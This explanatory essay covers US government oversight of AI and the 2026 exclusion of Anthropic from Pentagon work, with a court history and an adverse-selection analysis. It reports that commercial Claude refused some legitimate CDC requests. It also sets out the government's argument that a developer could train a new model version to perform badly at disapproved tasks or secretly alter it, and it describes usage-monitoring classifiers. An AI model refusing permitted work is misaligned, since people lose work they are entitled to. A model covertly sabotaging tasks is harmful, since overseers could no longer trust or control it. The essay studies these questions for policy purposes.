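# What happens to government oversight of AI when safety-focused developers leave defence and intelligence work

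## What oversight capacity is, and how AI models reach defence and intelligence agencies

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and armed forces and intelligence agencies buy from the same firms that serve banks, schools and the public. This is unusual for a military technology. Bowne (2023) pointed out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that national security needs and federal money drove earlier military technologies, whereas industry funds most AI and develops it for civilian purposes.

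A supplier with many other customers can more easily set terms. Some AI companies attach usage restrictions to their models, which are contract terms or company policies that forbid named uses, such as mass surveillance. A safety-focused developer is a company that accepts commercial costs to limit risky uses or releases of its models, though whether a particular company qualifies depends on the evidence. Governments sometimes reject such limits, arguing that the law and elected officials should decide how a state uses its tools. If the developer then leaves the work, or the government shuts it out, other suppliers take over. Those suppliers may set fewer limits, and the state may also lose the expertise and access it needs to judge the systems it runs.

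The main case is American. On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to four developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. (The department, also known as the Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes tuned on Pentagon data and to exchange technical findings with the department.

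Anthropic was already more deeply involved in this work than the other three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, which carry secret material (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Scientific American dates Anthropic's start on these networks to late 2024 and also says that, according to public accounts, its model Claude was the first there. Seven months after the awards, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal work in a dispute over two usage restrictions. A federal court ruled the ban unlawful in August 2026.

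### The parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a state's ability to know what an AI system does, test it, set limits on its use and enforce them. It covers both systems that companies sell and systems that the state's own agencies run. Researchers have divided the subject in several ways. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) lists six technical capacities, including assessment, access and verification. Five parts of oversight capacity matter most for understanding what changes when a supplier leaves, and an outsider can look for evidence of each.

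Expert staff come first because the other parts of oversight capacity depend on them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a scale for grading an oversight body's resources. A policy gets the lowest grade if it doesn't mention money or expertise, and the highest if it guarantees long-term, ring-fenced funding, names the expertise required and includes plans to recruit, train and keep staff. The scale measures promises, so headcounts and departures are a useful check on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most governments have persistent trouble building and retaining this expertise at scale, and gives this as a reason for private auditors to have the main role.

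Those staff need access to the model and to facts that the developer does not publish, such as how it trained the model and where its own tests found failures. An agency can have the model without having these facts. In the lawsuit over Anthropic's exclusion, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The users of a black box model, and to a large degree its makers, cannot interpret its inner workings. The access problem therefore arises with every supplier, whatever its policies.

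Testing takes secure computers, realistic tasks and people who know what a good answer looks like. The Pentagon has some of this. According to the same court order, the department and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations before it approves a new Claude model for operational use. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. It is harder to establish how thorough they are. Pozniak and Sania screened about 80,000 papers, most of them by title and abstract, and identified 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy, a field in which they include the use of force. Their count covers public research, not classified testing, but it suggests that government testers have few published methods to draw on.

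A government's bargaining power decides whether it can obtain access and testing rights. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that its contract requirements can spread well beyond military systems. But Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argued in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the fast commercial routes agencies use to buy AI make it hard to secure audit rights, transparency and protection against lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier because switching is slow, costly or risky. Having alternative suppliers strengthens the government's position. When the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified work in May 2026, its technology chief, Emil Michael, called it "irresponsible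 to be reliant on any one partner", as reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The useful evidence of bargaining power is how many suppliers can work on the same network, how long a switch takes, and what the contracts let the government inspect.

The last part of oversight capacity is information that reaches people outside the agency: legislators, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of US departments) and judges. This includes reports to Congress, published audits and court records. It took a lawsuit to put on the public record that Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon staff type into Claude.

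### Two relations that share a name

"Government oversight of AI" can mean the state overseeing developers by testing their models, regulating their conduct and writing conditions into contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, contributes to this kind of oversight. The phrase can also mean legislators, courts and inspectors overseeing the state's own use of AI, including by defence ministries and intelligence agencies.

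Strength in one kind of oversight does not guarantee strength in the other. An agency might test every model thoroughly, keep four suppliers in competition and tell Congress nothing about how it uses the model it chooses. The "any lawful use" term, a contract clause that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, shows the difference. It moves authority from the supplier to the agency, which gives the state more control over its developers but does not change whether anyone outside the agency can see how it uses that authority.

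The second relation is already weak. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an essay by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, describes how secrecy hides national security decisions from most of the people meant to check them. Congress has few staff and limited expertise for this work, and courts largely defer to the executive. AI adds a second layer of opacity, because officials who rely on a model's recommendation may be unable to explain it. In a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks called checks by Congress and the courts imperfect and reactive. The essay proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI, regular reports to Congress and a joint committee with permanent expert staff. It also includes technology companies among the outside parties that can constrain the executive, because they know things about their systems that the government needs to know. On that view,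 a developer's departure could weaken both relations.

### From the developer to a classified network

Before an AI model can run on a classified Pentagon network, someone has to sign a contract, host the model on approved computers, connect it to military data and get security clearance for the people and premises involved. Different firms often do these jobs, and how the jobs are divided affects who can control the model afterwards.

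The contract comes in several forms. An ordinary commercial purchase starts from the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, as Tillipman explained in Washington Technology. An agency that adds AI features to software it already licenses inherits the terms of the existing contract. The July 2025 awards took a third form, the "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the main federal procurement rules and contains whatever terms the two sides negotiate.

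The cloud host supplies the computers. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the data is. Level 5 covers controlled but unclassified information, and the department's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, runs at this level. Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense, for the most highly classified systems. Few companies are accredited for the upper levels, which is one reason developers seek partners.

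An integrator then builds the model into software that analysts and officers use. For Claude, the integrator was Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing defence business. At launch, customers used Claude through Palantir's AI platform, which ran it on an Amazon service inside Palantir's secure infrastructure, and both Palantir and Amazon held Level 6 accreditation (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Using an integrator complicates responsibility. Tillipman (2026) noted in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that rights and restrictions may be spread across several layers of contract, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model in the field. Anthropic had two channels into government, its direct award and Palantir's products.

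Security clearance also applies to the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic also built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025.

According to evidence that the government did not rebut in court during the 2026 dispute, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once it is deployed, and an update means training a new model and putting it through approval again. Pentagon officials had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. These limits result from how Anthropic delivers Claude and may not apply to other developers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes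 a cloud-only service in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety systems itself and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved in the work.

### Where a limit can sit

A ban on a particular use of a model can be enforced through law, contract, the model's training or monitoring of its use. These methods differ in who controls them and when they take effect.

The law binds an agency whether or not its suppliers agree. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict surveillance, and a Pentagon directive, which the department can revise, governs autonomous weapons. But legislators wrote much of this law before current AI existed, and the agency is the first to interpret what it permits. Rozenshtein (2026) objected during the dispute that ad hoc haggling, rather than Congress, was setting the rules for military AI.

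Contract terms can go further than the law, but they bind only the parties. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Tillipman explains that under standard procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must usually keep working and claim money afterwards, while under an other transaction agreement it has only the remedies it negotiated. A company can terminate the contract, but by then the use it objected to has already happened.

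Trained refusals take effect at the moment of use, on whatever network hosts the model, because developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts that were legitimate for the work of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude Gov refuses less and will handle classified documents and threat analysis where the civilian model might decline. Training is also a poor guard against a forbidden purpose that a user can break into harmless-looking requests.

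Monitoring tracks patterns of use, typically with classifiers, which are smaller programs that score prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden activity. Its value depends on who reads the scores. Anthropic's commercial service can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The version on Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything. An inspector inside the department might find this log useful, but Anthropic cannot use it to enforce its own terms. OpenAI says that it runs and updates the classifiers for its Pentagon service and can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. Its contract also allows use for "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman asked in Washington Technology which provision would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful use. The answer is not clear from the published excerpts. A supplier could therefore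 have more practical control under a contract with looser wording than under a stricter one that nobody outside the agency can check.

### Exit, exclusion and the cases between

People say an AI company is "leaving" defence work both when it decides not to seek, renew or continue government work (exit) and when a government bars it from that work (exclusion).

A company that never bids has exited, even without a public break. Its reasons may have nothing to do with ethics. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer, but that contract law and procurement practice were among the most significant obstacles. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because it did not think its safeguards were ready. A company that ends a contract or lets it lapse has also exited, and the government then loses a working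 relationship as well as a potential one.

Anthropic's case in the winter of 2025–26 was a failed negotiation, which neither word describes. Anthropic wanted the work, agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, and offered to help with a handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. A buyer that declines those terms has not barred the developer, and the court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor freely. A failed negotiation comes close to exclusion, however, when the buyer demands the same term in every contract, because a developer that keeps its limits cannot win any of them.

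The orders of February and March 2026 were exclusion in the full sense, and Anthropic had not decided to stop selling. The President told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon issued a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems.

Employees' open letters and resignations do not count as exit or exclusion of a developer, because the company remains a supplier. Hundreds of staff at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, which is an example of voice, the attempt to change an organisation's conduct from within. Resignations can still cause a supplier to lose the people who understand its safeguards.

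Because of these distinctions, the Anthropic case can only show how a government copes when it removes a supplier that wanted to stay and offered to ease the transition. A developer that chooses to leave may stop cooperating, so evidence about voluntary departures has to come from other cases.

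## How Anthropic came to be excluded from Pentagon work

The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years under Anthropic's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans before the two sides came into dispute over them. The fullest account of what changed is the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which rests largely on undisputed facts. The court found that the Pentagon had not identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

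The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language by email. The judge described these private negotiations as consistently respectful.

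Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It did not believe that Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model would answer the first objection but would not fill a gap in the law. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based both limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's conduct of operations. But in court the company also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to doubt that better test results would settle the dispute.

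### The memorandum and the deadline

In a memorandum on AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The department and Anthropic had already been arguing about the company's terms, and the order meant that an exception for Anthropic would now break a department-wide rule.

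Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the California court treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to military systems and the second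 treated it as indispensable to them.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely.

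### The orders and the paperwork

In a Truth Social post about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

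Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security followed. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

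The Pentagon wrote its formal justification after these announcements. Michael's four-page memorandum setting out the risk is dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' defence work. The California court dates this order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes at length from the later appeals court opinion, gives 6 March.

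### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Michael argued that contract terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic "an operational veto". The worry makes sense, because an officer planning a lawful operation would have to know whether a supplier's terms ruled out using Claude, and might have no time to ask. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, later defended the Pentagon on similar grounds. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that judges should give more weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

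The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and it described the telephone call as part of an offer to permit exceptions. Both sides were describing the same procedure, which would have loosened the limits but also required a commander to wait for Anthropic's answer.

The government did not back up the memorandum's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a deployed model. The Pentagon's account also changed within days. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration on 24 March, he wrote only about the risk in model updates.

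The argument about updates is stronger. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could train one to perform badly at tasks the company disapproves of. The department cannot keep using an old version forever. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. On this view, the refusal is evidence of motive, because Anthropic, unlike its competitors, had announced which lawful uses it opposed.

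Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. It submitted a detailed declaration about this testing as evidence that the tests would reveal any vulnerabilities. The government argued that changes to such an opaque technology might be hard to detect, but it offered no evidence that the tests would miss them. It also did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found any tampering. How much the Pentagon needs to trust a supplier depends on how well the Pentagon tests the supplier's products, but Michael's memorandum did not discuss the testing.

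Michael cited an incident connected to the 3 January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, Claude's integrator, about the technology's role in the raid.

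The incident is poor evidence of planned sabotage. Michael himself said the use was clearly permitted under the existing contract. The California court noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the orders of 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to it. A military customer might still reasonably dislike questions about a live operation from a supplier's executive, but a supplier that cannot see how its model is used has few ways to find out other than asking the integrator.

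The last reason was trust. Michael complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. A government lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that did not trust the company could simply stop buying from it. That works for direct purchases but is a less complete answer for subcontracts, where another firm chooses the model and builds it into a product for the Pentagon. The government raised this problem in court, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it, and ordinary procurement rules also offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

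### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and his use of each went before a different court. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might plant faulty or malicious components in military technology. The law covers only the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, for example by planting a harmful function in it. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain to Congress what the alternatives were.

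The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the actions of "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of dangerous acts includes "manipulate". Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explained that a supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under this law by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

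In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252, and restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

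The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713, but had not yet decided who was right. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. The panel acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Together, the two orders left Anthropic free to work with civilian agencies but shut out of new defence contracts.

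The judges' questions at the 19 May hearing suggested how they would divide. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and that Judge Gregory Katsas worried about its unpredictability. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". On 3 June the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation. Anthropic challenged that refusal in a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit joined it to the first.

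### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that section 3252 targets covert acts and hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Many technology suppliers could hide something in an update. In Lin's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had asked the department questions and publicly explained its refusal.

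Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech. The orders came the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and nobody there had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The government's argument about secret alterations also weakened its case, because if the department feared these regardless of its contractual rights, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

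The California court found that the department had given Anthropic no chance to respond before the orders took effect. The department had also broken its own rules, which require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and he did not discuss any in his letters to congressional committees. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

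Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael's "very close" email fits that conclusion, as do the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, a newer model, for cybersecurity. Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favour of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or had not acted.

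The ruling also bears on the Pentagon's oversight capacity. Lin found that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have corrected. What the department's testers knew may never have reached the officials who wrote the assessment. But Lin inferred that the department made its decision first and came up with the reasons afterwards. If so, the error is weak evidence about the department's expertise, because nobody relied on the assessment to make the decision.

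### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority's reasoning depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do, and the majority reasoned that a supplier that does this can deny the Pentagon a function it needs. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic's best technical argument was that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority conceded that the company cannot reach a deployed model, but answered that it trains its preferences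 into each new version and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on the remaining issues. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. It held that the need for speed justified giving Anthropic a hearing after the exclusion rather than before it. It considered any error in the notice harmless because Anthropic had later made its case to the department and lost. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the company was excluded for refusing an essential contract term, not for that advocacy.

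Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the nearby terms in the statute, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The case summary in Clearinghouse's litigation database, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk, but the passages from her dissent show the opposite.

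The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement between the courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition, so both courts could be right about their own statute. But they also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted and whether it had to act so fast, and neither question depends on the statutory definitions. Some of that disagreement may be because the courts reviewed partly different acts. Lin had to judge the President's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's attitude, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the formal exclusion.

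The majority's reading affects every AI supplier, because all developers train their models to behave in some ways and not others. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. If "manipulate" covers ordinary training, the definition alone hardly separates Anthropic from its competitors, and the outcome depends mostly on the Secretary's judgement of each supplier. The majority would answer that Congress intended the Secretary to make that judgement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that the law's legislative history points to a different kind of threat.

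Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request a week later. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under section 4713 remains in force.

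### Exclusion of a supplier that wanted to stay

Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon work rather than leaving by choice. It was still sending draft language in the first days of March, after the President had ordered agencies to stop using the company, and it went to court to recover the right to compete for the work. The designation also had a wider effect than a failed negotiation would have had, because it barred Anthropic as a subcontractor even where a defence company preferred Claude and was willing to accept Anthropic's terms.

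The exclusion is now narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced. It covers the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its dealings with defence contractors that are unrelated to Pentagon work. Before the injunction, one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had told the company they had doubts about working with it.

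These losses are evidence that Anthropic accepted a commercial cost to keep its limits, which is part of what defines a safety-focused developer. The size of the cost is less certain. Anthropic told the California court that full enforcement of the orders would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because the injunction had suspended most of the orders by then.

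## The adverse-selection argument, premise by premise

Anthropic lost defence business because it kept two limits on the use of its models. If the companies that lose business this way are usually the more careful ones, the government's remaining suppliers will be less careful on average. Economists call this adverse selection, where the terms of a market drive out the better participants and leave the worse ones. They developed the idea for markets in which buyers cannot judge what they are buying. The Pentagon can partly judge what it is buying, and this affects which remedies would work.

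### Markets with hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to explain adverse selection. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car). Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

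The same thing can happen to an agency that buys AI services. Suppose the agency values careful work at 10 and careless work at 5. Careful work costs the supplier 8, careless work costs 4, and half the suppliers are of each kind. Careful work would then produce a gain of 2, and careless work a gain of 1. But if the agency cannot tell the suppliers apart, it expects work worth 7.5 on average and will pay no more than that. A careful supplier would lose at least 0.5 on every contract, so it leaves. Once the agency realises that only careless suppliers remain, it will pay at most 5, and the gain of 2 from careful work is lost.

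The result depends on the share of suppliers that are careful. If that share is q, the agency will pay up to 5 + 5q, which covers a careful supplier's cost of 8 only when q is at least 0.6. With six careful suppliers in ten, the agency will pay just enough to cover that cost. If one of the six leaves for any reason, the most the agency will pay falls below 8, and the other five leave too.

Akerlof's own model has a more extreme outcome, in which nobody trades at any price even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to pay p. They also refuse any price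 above 2, because even when every car is for sale, the average car is worth only 1.5 to them.

A credible test of quality makes the trade possible again. In the agency's case, a supplier that can prove it is careful can charge between 8 and 10, and the test is worth having if it costs less than 2. Akerlof described several institutions with a similar role. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, and licences certify the skills of doctors and lawyers. For AI, the nearest equivalents are outside audits and pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release.

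### Selection by terms

Careful suppliers can also leave a market in which no information is hidden. Suppose four suppliers have safeguards that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the buyer knows the scores. The buyer offers each supplier a contract worth 6 on condition that it drops its own limits on use. Accepting would also harm each supplier, perhaps through lost staff, lost reputation or conflict with the company's purpose. Suppose this harm, in the same units as the contract, is ten times the supplier's score, or 9, 7, 4 and 2. The first two suppliers refuse because the harm would exceed the value of the contract, and the average score in the market falls from 0.55 to 0.30.

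Testing cannot solve this problem, because the buyer already knows which suppliers are careful. The buyer could raise the value of the contract above 9, and all four suppliers would sign. But they would then all work without their own limits, and the state would gain only the kinds of care that are still possible under such a contract, such as better model training. The buyer could instead accept some limits. If that halved the costs of signing to 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 1, all four would accept a contract worth 6. Legislators could also write the limits into law. An "any lawful use" contract would then exclude the disputed uses for every supplier, and signing it would cost a careful supplier much less.

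Under selection by terms, unlike in Akerlof's process, one supplier's departure does not lead others to leave. After the first two suppliers leave, the third still faces a cost of 4 and a contract worth 6, so it stays. Scarcity might even reverse part of the damage. If the buyer finds two suppliers too few and raises its offer to 7.5, the supplier with a score of 0.7 comes back.

Akerlof compared the car market with Gresham's law, the old rule that bad money drives out good, but noted that the comparison is incomplete. Unlike used-car buyers, people could presumably tell good coins from bad ones, but the two exchanged at the same rate. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is closer to Gresham's law, because the department knew about Anthropic's two limits when it rejected them. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum had the same effect as the equal exchange rate, because with identical terms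 in every AI contract, officials could no longer weigh a supplier's limits against the quality of its model.

Hidden quality still matters here because the Pentagon cannot see everything about any supplier's model. It objected to a hidden trait in Anthropic, the company's supposed willingness to alter Claude in secret. If that fear was justified, Anthropic's refusal to sign was useful information, and excluding the company removed an unreliable supplier. A commander who needs a tool to work in every lawful operation might rank the four suppliers in the opposite order from a legislator who worries about surveillance. Better testing of each new version of Claude would address the fear of secret changes, but not the open disagreement about surveillance.

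The four-supplier example also assumes that the contract costs the most for the suppliers with the best safeguards. If it instead cost the two careful suppliers 4 and 2 and the two careless ones 9 and 7, the careless pair would leave and the average score would rise to 0.80. A developer with large civilian sales can also refuse a government contract more easily than one that depends on it, whatever the quality of its safeguards.

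### The five premises

Applied to governments and AI developers, the argument has five premises:

1. The developers that leave government work, or that a government excludes, are more cautious than those that stay.
2. The state still wants the work done.
3. Other companies are capable of doing it.
4. Those companies work under fewer limits.
5. Nothing else supplies the limits that the state has lost.

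The conclusion is that government oversight of AI weakens. The argument needs all five premises, so it can fail even if each one is plausible. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. In practice the premises are connected and can be partly true, so the size of each effect also matters.

A refusal is weak evidence for premise 1. A company may turn down defence work because its staff or civilian customers would object, or because the contracts are too much trouble. The procurement obstacles that Bowne described also favour established contractors, whether or not they are careful. But the premise only has to hold as a general tendency, and a company that gives up existing business because it objects to specific uses is different from one that never bids. Testing the premise would require comparing developers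 on evidence other than their refusals.

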